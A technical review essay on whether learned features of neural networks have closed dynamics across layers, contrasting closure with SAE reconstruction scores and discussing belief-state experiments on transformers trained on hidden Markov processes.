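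The details this description omits have large effects. In the longer *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld replace one block with another that has the same coarse value. The difference spreads through the row without limit, yet the coarse descriptions of the two runs stay identical. A set of features could likewise be closed while omitting details that change many of the later activations, as long as those changes never affect the features.

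Rule 184 is a simple model of traffic in which a car moves right if the next cell is empty. The number of cars is conserved, and for blocks of two cells, the number of cars in each block follows a closed rule. For blocks of four, the coarse description that Israeli and Goldenfeld found has six states, one more than the number of possible car counts. So a closed description may need to track more than the conserved quantity.

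Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse-grainings for 240 of the 256 elementary cellular automaton rules, and don't know whether the other 16 have none or only need larger blocks. Some of these coarse-grainings are trivial. For example, rule 110 can carry out any computation, but it never produces the sequence 01010. A coarse cell that records only whether a block of five cells is 01010 is therefore always 0 after the first coarse step. This description is closed, but it gives no information about what rule 110 computes.

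### Proposals for neural networks

Greenspan and colleagues propose applying renormalisation to neural networks, in a research programme they call scale-aware interpretability. They want tools that find a network's natural scales, rank features by their importance at each scale, and limit how much the discarded details can matter. Ideally, the tools would guarantee that changing only the discarded details could not alter a chosen behaviour by more than a fixed amount. The researchers also want coarse variables to summarise everything in the finer ones that matters for that behaviour, a requirement they compare to the Markov property.

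Dictionary size offers one kind of scale, since a small dictionary's feature for scientists may split into features for Einstein and Turing in a larger one. But Greenspan and colleagues point out that reconstruction accuracy doesn't limit the effect of what a dictionary misses. They also describe real-space mutual information, a method from physics that chooses coarse variables by how well they predict. It searches for a summary of one region that shares as much information as possible with distant regions, ignoring a buffer zone in between.

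The paper is a position paper that leaves both of its main proposals for future work: a toy model that shows how networks organise features by scale, and a general tool for extracting such features from real models. Much of the evidence it reviews comes from very wide networks, simple networks or artificial data.

*Renormalization Redux*, an earlier post from the research organisation PIBBSS, argues for using quantum field theory, in which renormalisation originated. In the limit of infinite width, a network's neurons behave like non-interacting particles, and the theory adds their interactions as corrections to this limit. The post cites experiments on handwritten digits in which renormalised descriptions predicted better than the uncorrected limit. It warns that these results are unlikely to carry over to models that have to learn richer features.

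### Does depth act as a scale?

*Renormalization Redux* describes one theory in which each layer of a network much wider than it is deep gives a new description with the low-level features averaged out, much as an image classifier combines curve detectors into cat detectors. GPT-2 small, which is 64 times as wide as it is deep, has suitable proportions. But Greenspan and colleagues explain that this layer-by-layer analysis applies to networks at initialisation, when their weights are random. It helps engineers choose initial weights that let signals reach the output, but it doesn't show that the later layers of a trained model give coarser descriptions.

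There are also reasons to doubt it for transformers. The residual stream has as many dimensions at the last layer as at the first, and the skip connection lets fine details pass through unchanged. The last layers also have to predict an exact token, which may depend on a detail as small as the spelling of a name.

Greenspan and colleagues reply that they aren't claiming networks are strictly renormalisable. They expect researchers to have to discover the natural scale, which may combine several measures, such as the length of text a feature depends on. This is reasonable, and closure doesn't require depth to be a scale. In the cellular automata, coarse-graining merges cells, while the rule advances the system through time. For a language model, dictionary size could set the level of detail, and the layers could serve as the steps for testing whether features at that level are closed.

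### Are there fast variables and conserved quantities?

The need for separate time scales is a more serious problem. A fast variable would have to fade within a layer or two, but the skip connection preserves whatever the layers don't overwrite. In the two-variable example, this corresponds to $d = 1$, so a dropped detail never fades and may not matter until many layers later.

Language has slow variables, such as the topic or the speaker, which Greenspan and colleagues contrast with details of grammar. These variables change slowly from token to token, but they need not change slowly from layer to layer. Koopman spectra, the eigenvalues that Dhor and Chen study, are one way to measure how slowly variables change across layers.

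Greenspan and colleagues mention low-variance directions in activation space as signs that networks ignore many details. But low variance doesn't make a direction fast or harmless to discard, since a rarely active feature has little variance and may still determine the output when it is active. They acknowledge a similar danger, that a detail may shrink under coarse-graining and still affect large-scale behaviour. To check for this, they propose disturbing the discarded directions and measuring whether the behaviour changes.

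The skip connection also provides a kind of conserved quantity. If a layer writes nothing along some direction $v$ of the residual stream, then $v \cdot x$ is the same before and after that layer. Such a feature is closed only because it doesn't change. Energy in a gas is more useful because it helps determine the pressure and temperature. Greenspan and colleagues mention conservation laws for one very small network, but these concern its training, not the passage of an input through its layers.

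Symmetry can also produce closed descriptions, as in the models of opinion where swapping any two people changed nothing. Greenspan and colleagues report a proof by Rosas that symmetries of this kind are sufficient for closed descriptions. But trained networks generally lack this symmetry, because exchanging two directions in the residual stream would change what the network does.

A reader of *Renormalization Redux* raised a similar objection, asking whether field theory could use chemical data on every point in a tiger's body to explain its organs and tissues, or only its overall thermodynamics. The authors replied that they don't want to assume that networks are uniform. Physicists can describe a metal with impurities by treating the nearest impurities individually and the distant ones as statistical noise. The authors hope to explain a network's behaviour similarly, with a few specific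 circuits and a statistical background.

As a first step, they suggest that when an interpretation misses part of the activations, that part should be modelled as random noise with the correlations found in the data, instead of reporting only its size. This would be a good approximation if later layers respond only to the noise's overall statistics. If the missing part includes a specific fact that a later layer uses, the description needs another feature.

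## How closure differs from reconstruction accuracy

### The usual scores

The most common way to judge a dictionary is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), the squared reconstruction error divided by the variance of the activations:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|X-\hat X\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|X-\mathbb{E}X\|^2}.$$

Reconstruction error, measured as the fraction of variance unexplained, is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for always guessing the average activation. Using more features makes reconstruction easier, so researchers compare dictionaries at the same L0, the average number of features active on one input. An error of a given size counts equally in every direction, so a dictionary reduces its error most by capturing the directions with the most variance, whether or not the rest of the network uses them.

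Other scores measure the effect on the model's output. The researcher replaces the activation with its reconstruction, runs the remaining layers and sees how much worse the model predicts text. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, define the loss recovered as

$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0},$$

where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal prediction loss, $H^*$ is the loss with the reconstruction, and $H_0$ is the loss when the activation is set to zero. Suppose these are 3.0, 3.4 and 11. The score is then 0.95, which sounds excellent, although a rise from 3.0 to 3.4 is a large loss of ability. If the comparison used the average activation instead of zero, and this gave a loss of 7, the same dictionary would score 0.90. A related measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after the replacement. It detects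 any change in these probabilities, including changes that leave the average loss the same.

Karvonen and colleagues combine the loss recovered with seven other metrics:

| Metric | A dictionary scores well if |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | the model predicts text almost as well from the reconstructions |
| Sparse probing | one or a few features are enough to detect a named concept |
| Feature absorption | a general feature, such as "starts with S", has no unexplained gaps that more specific features fill |
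| Automated interpretability | a language model can describe a feature well enough to predict when it is active |
| RAVEL | editing features can move Paris to Japan without changing the language spoken there |
| Unlearning | suppressing features removes knowledge of one subject and spares the rest |
| Spurious correlation removal | deleting a few features stops a classifier of professions from relying on gender |
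| Targeted probe perturbation | deleting the features for one class harms the detection of that class only |

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven kinds, compared them on eight metrics, and found that better reconstruction did not reliably bring better results on the other metrics. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn small dictionaries nested inside larger ones, reconstructed slightly less accurately but led on five of the eight. Each metric scores a single dictionary at a single layer, so no score depends on whether that dictionary's features predict those of the next layer.

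Some of these metrics also have faults. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) checks six of the benchmark's evaluations on artificial activations built from about 16,000 known features. Shi and colleagues report that a dictionary containing 4,096 of the true features, with their exact values, ranked below 11 of 35 trained dictionaries on spurious correlation removal. Reconstruction can be just as misleading about which features are real. Shi and colleagues also describe an artificial test by Korznikov and colleagues in which two common kinds of SAE explained about 67 per cent of the variance but found only 3 of the 3,200 true directions.

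### When good reconstruction guarantees closure

Perfect reconstruction does guarantee closure. Let $\psi_\ell$ be the decoder at layer $\ell$, so that $\hat x = \psi_\ell(\varphi_\ell(x))$. If $\hat x = x$ for every state, one can predict the next features by decoding the present ones, applying the layer and encoding the result:

$$g_\ell(z) = \varphi_{\ell+1}\big(F_\ell(\psi_\ell(z))\big).$$

Now suppose that the reconstruction is off by at most $\varepsilon$. Suppose also that the layer followed by the next encoder is $K$-Lipschitz, which means that it never increases the distance between two states by more than a factor of $K$. The error of the same rule is then

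$$\big\|\varphi_{\ell+1}(F_\ell(x)) - \varphi_{\ell+1}(F_\ell(\hat x))\big\| \;\le\; K\,\|x-\hat x\| \;\le\; K\varepsilon.$$

Here $x$ is the joint state of all token positions, so the reconstruction has to be good at every position that attention reads from.

Squaring and averaging the inequality gives a version for FVU. If $\varepsilon_\ell$ is the fraction of the next features' variance that the present features cannot explain, and $\mathrm{Var}$ is the total variance over all coordinates, then

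$$\varepsilon_\ell \;\le\; K^2 \cdot \mathrm{FVU} \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X_\ell)}{\mathrm{Var}(Z_{\ell+1})}.$$

This bound is often too loose to be useful. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured an FVU of 0.174 for a public ReLU dictionary at layer 3 of Pythia-70M. If the two variances are equal, the bound is below 1, and therefore informative, only if $K$ is less than about 2.4.

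Features can be closed even if they reconstruct activations poorly. Suppose a decoder returns half of every activation. If the activations average zero, the FVU is 0.25, but no information is lost, because doubling the decoded vector before applying the layer recovers the activation. The penalty used to train ReLU dictionaries causes a milder form of this error by shrinking the feature values. FVU counts the shrinkage as error even where a rule for predicting the next features could correct it.

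Neither reconstruction accuracy nor closure guarantees a useful description. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct perfectly with an L0 of 1 by giving each activation its own feature. Such a dictionary would also be closed, but the rule $g_\ell$ would be an infinite lookup table.

### Why thresholds break the guarantee

The bound requires that small errors in the encoder's input cause only small changes in its output. ReLU encoders meet this requirement because a feature's activation rises continuously from zero, but TopK and JumpReLU encoders do not, because an activation can jump from zero to a nonzero value.

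A TopK encoder that keeps only the largest score turns two features' scores of 0.50 and 0.49 into the code $(0.50, 0)$. If a small error swaps the scores, the code becomes $(0, 0.50)$, so it moves 50 times as far as the scores do. With scores of 0.500 and 0.499 it would move 500 times as far, so no finite $K$ works for all activations. In a JumpReLU encoder with a threshold of 0.3, raising a score from 0.299 to 0.301 changes the feature's value from 0 to 0.301.

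The bound still holds wherever the error doesn't change which features are active. For TopK, Li proves that the selection stays the same if every score moves by less than half the gap between the lowest score kept and the highest one dropped, provided both are positive. Li tested how often real selections change on five pairs of public TopK dictionaries for neighbouring layers of small Pythia models, setting one active feature at a time to zero and recomputing the features at the next layer. The set of active features changed in 74 to 89 per cent of cases. Weakening the feature by only 10 per cent changed the set in 19 to 25 per cent of cases.

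When the set of selected features changed, the features that entered or left it accounted for 73 to 84 per cent of the squared change in the next layer's code. For a pair of ReLU dictionaries, features that crossed zero accounted for only 5 per cent of the squared change.

A rule for TopK features can handle the switches by predicting every feature's score and then selecting the largest. Li tested this on attribution graphs, which use derivatives to estimate how changing one feature affects later ones. The usual method keeps the original selection. Its median error for layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M was 0.739, where predicting no change gives an error of 1. Selecting again after the change reduced the median error to 0.121.

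But when Li put the predicted features back into the model, the new selection forecast the output worse than the original one, even though its feature predictions were more accurate. On a task of choosing the verb form that agrees with the subject, the average error was 0.285 with the new selection, 0.146 with the original one and 0.237 for predicting no change. When one feature replaces another, the decoded vector changes more than the model's own activation does, and a change in the reconstruction error cancels the excess. Li's test patched in the change in the decoded vector without the change in the reconstruction error.

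Some of a TopK dictionary's closure error may therefore come from the encoder switching between features, which matters little to the network. Testing closure on the scores before selection as well would help separate this error from error caused by information the features lack.

### Accurate but not closed, closed but not accurate

Even with smooth encoders, the two criteria can rank features in opposite orders. Let the state be a pair of independent numbers $(u, v)$, where $u$ has mean 0 and variance 99, and $v$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The layer computes

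$$u' = uv, \qquad v' = v.$$

For example, $u$ might be how favourable the words in a film review are, and $v$ whether a "not" reverses their meaning.

If $u$ is the only feature, the best reconstruction replaces $v$ with its average, 0. This loses 1 of the 100 units of variance, so the FVU is 0.01. But $u'$ is equally likely to be $u$ or $-u$, so the best prediction of it is 0, and $u$ explains none of its variance. Knowing $u$ gives the size of $u'$ but no information about its sign, so the closure gap is 1 bit. If $v$ is the only feature, the FVU is 0.99, yet $v$ predicts its own next value perfectly.

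This is consistent with the Lipschitz bound. Replacing $v$ with 0 introduces an error of 1 in the state, but the layer multiplies that error by $u$, which is typically about 10, so the constant $K$ must be at least that large.

Scores based on the output don't measure closure either. Suppose the model's output depends only on $v'$. Splicing in the reconstruction from $v$ then leaves the output unchanged, so the KL divergence is zero even though the FVU is 0.99. If the output depends on $u'$ instead, the same reconstruction ruins it, although $v$ is just as closed as before. The KL divergence can also be low for features that are not closed, if later layers discard whatever the features don't predict.

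Large language models also have low-variance components with large effects. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues on vectors that represent concepts in proprietary models. The researchers isolated the part of each vector that lay along a few directions to which the model's later output was especially sensitive. This part held only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance. They asked the model to name a member of a category and replaced this part of the concept's vector with the same part of a second concept's vector. The second concept appeared among the top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with only 5 per cent when they replaced the rest of the vector instead.

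The survey also cites an opposite example from Braun and colleagues, who found that the direction with the most variance at one site had no effect on the output after the first token. An ordinary SAE used 593 features for this direction, whereas one trained to preserve the model's output used two. Both results concern the output rather than the next layer's features, but they make it unlikely that variance is a reliable guide to what later layers use.

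### Error nodes

The error nodes in Ameisen and colleagues' attribution graphs come from a replacement model, the original network with some components swapped for transcoders. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, build one for FLUX.1, a transformer that generates images, by the same method:

1. Run the original model on one input and record its internal values.
2. Fix the attention weights, and the scale factors that the model uses to normalise its activations, at their recorded values.
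3. Replace each MLP with its transcoder, and add back the recorded error $e = \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)$.

The result is a local replacement model, which gives exactly the original output on that input. As long as the same features stay active, everything in it is linear. The score $h$ of a later feature is therefore a sum of separate contributions. Slightly simplified, it is

$$h = b + \sum_i z_i\,(d_i \cdot \gamma_i) + \sum_k e_k \cdot \gamma_k + \sum_p x_0^{(p)} \cdot \gamma_p,$$

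where $z_i$ is the value of an earlier feature, $d_i$ is its decoder direction, $e_k$ is the error of one transcoder at one position, $x_0^{(p)}$ is the input vector at position $p$, and $b$ is a constant. Each $\gamma$ is the gradient of $h$ at the place where that term enters the residual stream, so it measures how sensitive the later feature is there.

The terms $e_k \cdot \gamma_k$ are the contributions of the error nodes. They measure what the features leave out but the later feature still uses. FVU counts all of $e_k$, but an error orthogonal to $\gamma_k$ contributes nothing to the later feature, while even a small error along $\gamma_k$ can change whether that feature is active.

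A local replacement model matches the original perfectly because step 3 copies the errors from the original run, so the match is no evidence that its features are sufficient. Ameisen and colleagues' replacement score is more informative. It measures the share of influence from input to output that travels along paths without an error node. According to Shi and colleagues, the score was 0.37 for transcoders that each cover one layer and 0.61 for a cross-layer transcoder of the same total size. Even in the better case, 39 per cent of the influence passed through errors. Part of the improvement may be due to shorter paths, which are less likely to include an error node. The average path length fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3, while a second score, based on single connections, rose only from 0.78 to 0.80.

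Marks and colleagues found that about 100 SAE features could account for most of Pythia-70M's behaviour on subject–verb agreement, but that removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely disrupted the model. Li found a similar dependence on the errors when predicting the effect, two layers later, of deleting a feature. A prediction that passed through the decoded features of the middle layer had an error of 0.884, or 0.999 with the improved selection, which is hardly better than predicting no change. A prediction that stayed in the residual stream throughout had an error of 0.053.

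Engels and colleagues could predict part of an SAE's error vector from the activation with a linear map, so these errors are not just random noise. The map explained between 0.15 and 0.72 of the variance, averaged over coordinates, depending on the dictionary.

Error nodes can carry influence even when there is no closure gap. If a transcoder always returned half of the correct output, its error nodes would carry as much influence as its features, but the features would determine the errors exactly. A closure test would have to check whether the features can predict the part of the error that affects later features. Engels and colleagues predicted the error from the full activation, which is easier.

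### When neurons replace transcoders

A large-scale comparison of neurons and transcoders shows that the accuracy of a set of features doesn't always predict its usefulness. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only the most active neurons in each MLP of several language models and set the others to zero. Neurons in these models can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so they counted each neuron as two features, one for each sign, and kept between 32 and 128 at a time.

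With no further changes, this worked badly. In Gemma 3 4B, the FVU of the MLP outputs was above 1, which is worse than guessing the average, and the KL divergence was high. Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained a linear correction for each layer,

$$\hat y = W y + b,$$

where $y$ is the output of the remaining neurons. The training minimised both the FVU at each layer and the KL divergence from the original model. The KL divergence fell below that of the transcoders, while the FVU remained substantially higher. This pattern held across the models they tested. Extra correction terms, including a direct connection from the layer's input, reduced the FVU further but not the KL divergence. Some of what a transcoder gains in reconstruction therefore appears to be irrelevant to the model's output.

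If the remaining neurons don't carry some piece of information about a text, a fixed linear map can't recover it. The large improvement in KL divergence therefore shows that these neurons already carried much of the information the model needed, but that the MLP's original output weights decoded it poorly once the other neurons were removed.

The result only partly favours neurons. Their correction was fitted partly to KL divergence, the same measure on which they then did better. Google's transcoders for Gemma had higher replacement scores at the usual levels of sparsity, and transcoders were far better at representing specific two-word phrases. For 75.6 per cent of 1,500 phrases, the text that most strongly activated the best transcoder feature contained the phrase, compared with almost none for neurons. The experiment also didn't test whether the neurons active at one layer predict those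 active at the next.

Another of their measurements is more relevant to closure. They compared the Jacobian of an MLP, the matrix that describes how its output responds to small changes in its input, with that of its transcoder. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was only about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. Nearly all of it came from "neuron features", whose encoder and decoder directions closely match those of a single neuron. The other features alone reached about 0.05. A transcoder can therefore predict an MLP's output on ordinary text without responding to input changes as the MLP does, and rules built from its features may then fail on edited activations.

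Neuron features were also the most reproducible. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders with 128,000 features from different random seeds, about 16,500 features appeared in both, and about 11,100 of these were neuron features.

### Equal accuracy, different graphs

When features vary between seeds, so do the attribution graphs built from them. Li trained eight pairs of TopK dictionaries on layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, with 16,384 features each and 32 active at a time. Six pairs started from different seeds. The other two shared a seed but saw the training data in different orders. Reconstruction accuracy gives almost no reason to prefer any of them, since FVU ranged only from 0.1090 to 0.1094 at layer 3 and from 0.155 to 0.156 at layer 4.

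To compare the graphs, Li expressed each feature direction in one dictionary as a combination of a few directions in another, then used these combinations to translate the second graph into the first graph's terms. The score is the share of the first graph's squared connection strengths that the translation reproduces. For the features active in the first dictionary, the score was 0.85 when the second graph included all its features and 0.47 when it included only its own active features, as attribution graphs normally do.

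Most of the loss came from features just below the cutoff. Restoring the 10 per cent of inactive features closest to the cutoff recovered 73 per cent of the loss, whereas restoring a random 10 per cent recovered 11 per cent. The dictionaries therefore contain much the same connections in different combinations, and small differences in score determine which connections appear in a graph. The two runs with the same seed had nearly as large a drop, 0.34 compared with 0.38, so fixing the seed would not solve the problem.

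Longer training may not solve feature instability either. Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on between 10 million and 10 billion tokens and found that the share of unstable features fell at first but levelled off at about 8 per cent.

A closure test might distinguish between dictionaries that FVU cannot, but Li's graphs don't show whether it can. The graphs use derivatives calculated from the full activation, so they describe how features influence each other but don't test whether the features alone determine what comes next.

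### Combining closure with recovery

Closure and reconstruction accuracy concern different errors. Liu and Zhang (2026) argue in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* that a usable coarse-graining must keep two errors small. The first is the closure defect, the coarse rule's largest prediction error. The second is the error in recovering the detailed state from the coarse one.

They make this point about causal emergence, a theory that looks for coarse descriptions whose present states determine their next states especially strongly. Its original method chose the description with the highest score for this, without checking that the coarse rule matched the detailed dynamics. Later versions also require the coarse states to predict the detailed ones to a set accuracy. For the earlier example, the two errors are:

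| Features | Recovery error (FVU) | Unexplained variance of next features |
|---|---|---|
| a constant | 1 | none to explain |
| $v$ | 0.99 | 0 |
| $u$ | 0.01 | 1 |
| $u$ and $v$ | 0 | 0 |

Requiring a description to recover some information about the detailed state rules out a constant, which is closed but useless. Requiring it to recover the full state would also rule out some of the best descriptions in physics. In the Ehrenfest model with 40 molecules, the number in the first chamber follows an exact rule that depends only on that number. When the number is 20, the molecules could be in any of about 138 billion arrangements, and the count doesn't identify which one. That information isn't needed to study the flow of gas between the chambers.

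How much detail a description should recover therefore depends on its purpose, and Liu and Zhang leave the choice of constraints to each field. For a language model, it is reasonable to recover the detail that affects the output. A researcher could set limits on L0 and on the KL divergence caused by splicing in the reconstruction, then choose the dictionary within those limits that has the smallest closure error. The closure error could be any of the measures defined earlier or, for linear rules, Dhor and Chen's invariance residual. In the example, $v$ alone would be enough under this procedure if the output depends only on $v'$, even though $v$ leaves out 99 per cent of the variance. Both features would be needed if the output depends on $u'$.

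## Tests on transformers whose hidden states are known

Researchers can check a language model's features against a right answer if they generate its training text from a process whose hidden states they know. They can't do this for a model trained on ordinary text, because nobody knows which variables it should track.

### Hidden Markov models and beliefs

A hidden Markov model is a Markov chain whose states an observer can't see. At each step it emits a token and moves to a new state. Let $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ be the probability that a chain in state $i$ emits token $x$ and moves to state $j$. An ideal predictor keeps a belief $\eta$, a row vector with the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. When a token $x$ arrives, the new belief is

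$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a process that repeats 0, 1 and a random digit. An observer who starts at an unknown point and sees a 1 should believe with probability $\tfrac{2}{3}$ that it was the fixed 1. If another 1 follows, the first must have been the fixed one. If a 0 follows, two positions in the cycle remain equally likely, and the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. An observer who has seen nothing gives the next digit the same odds, but the two beliefs differ about later digits. After 1, 0, the next two digits can't both be 0, while an observer who has seen nothing gives this a probability of $\tfrac{1}{6}$.

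Synthetic data of this kind come with the transition law, the ideal beliefs and the true state at every token. Comparing a network's loss with the ideal predictor's also shows how well the network has learned its task.

### From tokens to layers

Beliefs are strictly closed features because the current belief and the next token determine the next belief. The token is an outside input, like the attention output in a rule for layers.

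These steps go from one token to the next, but a transformer doesn't compute each belief from the previous one. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) studied how a one-layer transformer computes its beliefs. Attention adds up a separate correction for each earlier token, each computed as if that token were the only evidence. A correction's weight is multiplied by a constant factor for each token of distance, 0.55 in one of their networks. The MLP then brings the sum close to the ideal belief.

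A rule that maps each belief to the next can therefore be exact without describing any step of the network's computation. The same method can still be applied to layers by fitting a rule to activations, testing it on new sequences, repeating the test on an untrained network, and editing the activations. Training methods may also carry over. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) adds a loss for predicting the network's internal state at the next token, which encourages the network to form belief states.

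### Beliefs in the residual stream

Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained a transformer on Mess3, a process with three hidden states and three tokens. A belief about the three states is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty about one state. The beliefs that Mess3 can produce form a fractal, and a linear map from the 64-dimensional residual stream to the triangle reproduced this fractal. The fractal emerged gradually during training. When the researchers shuffled which belief belonged to which text, the fitted map sent every activation to the centre of the triangle.

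In a second process, each pair of random bits is followed by their XOR. It has 36 possible belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next token. Distances between the beliefs decoded from the network closely matched the true distances ($R^2 = 0.95$), but matched differences in next-token probabilities much less well ($R^2 = 0.31$). However, the researchers could decode these beliefs only from all layers together, so a dictionary trained on any one layer would have missed part of the state. They also tested only whether the beliefs were present, not how the network updates them.

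Later experiments used more complicated processes. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five independent hidden processes into a single stream of tokens. Representing a joint belief about all five takes $3^5 - 1 = 242$ dimensions, while representing five separate beliefs takes 10 in total. The trained network used about 10. *Beliefs in feedback* extends this to processes that influence each other. In its main experiment, replacing the belief about one agent with a belief from another text moved the output about 98 per cent of the way to the prediction that matches the new belief, though such edits had less effect for some other processes.

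Networks may settle near the ideal beliefs without reaching them. Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, trained one transformer on Mess3 for 100 million steps. The error of the decoded beliefs fell for tens of millions of steps, then rose and began to level off. Cifuentes (2026), in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, shows that under mild conditions, the smallest predictive models of two nearly identical processes are nearly the same. This is a reason to expect different networks to end up with similar states even if they don't reach the ideal beliefs.

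Belief states also appear in ordinary language models. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models 20,000-token prompts generated by 40 hidden Markov models. Linear maps decoded the beliefs with a peak $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99. The researchers measured how much history the models' predictions used by comparing them with those of predictors that use only the last $k$ tokens. On four representative processes, Qwen3.5-9B was as accurate as such a predictor with $k$ between about 4 and 11.

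One of their interventions bears directly on closure between layers. They changed the belief at a single layer and decoded next-token probabilities at later layers. Changes made beyond roughly the first third of the network usually persisted, but after earlier changes, later layers tended to restore the original probabilities. The belief decoded at those early layers didn't determine the probabilities at later layers, because the rest of the activation, or attention to other tokens, still supplied the original information.

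### Recovering the transition law

Decoding a belief from activations shows that the information is present, but not that a simple description of the activations has closed dynamics. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) tests whether activations fall into a few groups whose transitions follow the hidden chain's transition law.

X trained two-layer transformers on sequences of 40 tokens from a chain with four hidden states and six tokens. The transition matrix $T$ stayed the same, but the tokens were more or less informative about the state. The first state emits its most likely token with probability 0.78 in the easy version, 0.45 in the medium one and 0.24 in the hard one. Each version had five random seeds, and all 15 networks came within 0.02 nats per token of the ideal predictor's validation loss. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.) The analysis then went as follows:

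1. Sort the activations after the second layer into four clusters with K-means, which places four centres so that the squared distances from activations to their nearest centre are small.
2. Match each cluster to a hidden state, using the true labels of the same sequences.
3. On new sequences, count how often each cluster follows each other cluster. This gives an estimated transition matrix $\hat T$.
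4. Measure the error as the average divergence between the rows of the two matrices, $\tfrac{1}{4}\sum_i D(T_i\,\|\,\hat T_i)$.

A matrix that made all transitions equally likely would have an error of 0.367 nats. The mean errors were:

| Version | Trained network | Untrained network | Shuffled labels | SAE on trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 | 0.117 |
| Medium | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 | 0.258 |
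| Hard | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 | 0.416 |

Compared with shuffled labels, the easy version looks like a clear success and the medium version like a partial one. In the hard version, the clusters contain almost no trace of the law. X repeated the experiment with a second transition matrix, for which assigning equal probabilities would give an error of 0.410. The errors again rose as the tokens became less informative, from 0.158 to 0.324 to 0.466.

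### What an untrained network can do

The untrained network has the same architecture but random weights, so it can't have learned the transition law. In the easy version it does almost as well as the trained one, and the difference of 0.0055 is well within the variation between seeds. This is probably because random layers still preserve information about the latest token. When that token usually identifies the state, clusters of similar tokens follow each other much as the states do.

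Training shows a benefit only in the medium version, where the benefit averages 0.049 nats and appears in every seed. Even there, the untrained network improves on equal probabilities by about two thirds as much as the trained network does.

X also clustered the last four tokens directly, without any network, and got errors of 1.032, 0.964 and 0.779, all far worse than assigning equal probabilities. Recent tokens could still be informative, because k-means gives all four positions the same weight, so its clusters need not follow the latest token.

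Training made even less difference to how well beliefs could be decoded. A linear map from the trained network's activations recovered the ideal beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.925, 0.849 and 0.777 in the three versions. Measured by divergence from the ideal beliefs, the untrained network did about as well (0.0319, against 0.0291 for the trained network, in the easy version, and practically equal in the others). A linear map from the last four tokens did better than either network. Accurate decoding of beliefs is therefore weak evidence of learning unless untrained networks fail on the same process.

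The usual scores for SAEs have a similar weakness. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models and on versions of them with random weights. In many settings, the two sets of SAEs scored similarly on reconstruction and on how well a language model could describe their features. The gap was larger for the smallest models. In later layers, features from trained models did respond to a wider range of tokens than those from random models, which still responded to only one or a few.

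*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) measures how many features on one side of an MLP affect each feature on the other, and finds fewer such connections in trained networks than in random ones. The results of a closure test should also be compared between trained and random networks, because the skip connection can make features easy to predict even in a random network.

A subtler control trains a network on text that differs only in the transition law. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, had Gemma-2-2B write text while one of eight SAE directions, added to its residual stream, influenced its choice of words. The eight directions formed a ring, and the active direction could move only to one of its two neighbours. A small transformer trained on this text represented the ideal belief about the active direction with an $R^2$ of 0.49. A second transformer,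 trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven, still reached 0.41 on the ring text. Most of the decodable belief therefore came from recognising the eight influences, and learning the ring's transitions added only a little.

### Memory and interventions

X also tested whether the clusters have the Markov property. He fitted three predictors of the next cluster. The first uses neither the present nor the previous cluster, the second uses the present one, and the third uses both. If the clusters were exactly Markov, adding the previous cluster would not improve the prediction.

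| Version | Gain from the present cluster (nats) | Further gain from the previous cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.104 | 0.011 |
| Medium | 0.032 | 0.005 |
| Hard | 0.0004 | slightly negative |

The clusters are thus roughly Markov in the easy and medium versions. The previous cluster also adds nothing in the hard version, but only because the clusters there are barely predictable. A small gain from adding the previous cluster is therefore not enough reason to choose a set of clusters. These comparisons also use only the clusters' own history, so they can't show whether the clusters are closed.

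X edited activations in two ways to test whether the clusters affect the output. State forcing replaces an activation with the centre of a cluster and measures how far the output diverges from a target state's token probabilities. A donor swap replaces an activation with a real one from another sequence and measures how much the output changes.

| Version | Forcing: no edit | Forcing: centre for target state | Forcing: centre for another state | Swap: same cluster | Swap: different cluster |
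|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.785 | 0.323 | 0.938 | 0.009 | 0.236 |
| Medium | 0.385 | 0.188 | 0.394 | 0.007 | 0.080 |
| Hard | 0.039 | 0.022 | 0.023 | 0.001 | 0.003 |

In the easy and medium versions, the cluster's identity clearly matters. In the hard version, the right and wrong centres work equally well. Swaps between clusters still change the output three times as much as swaps within one, but both effects are tiny, partly because all four hidden states give similar token probabilities.

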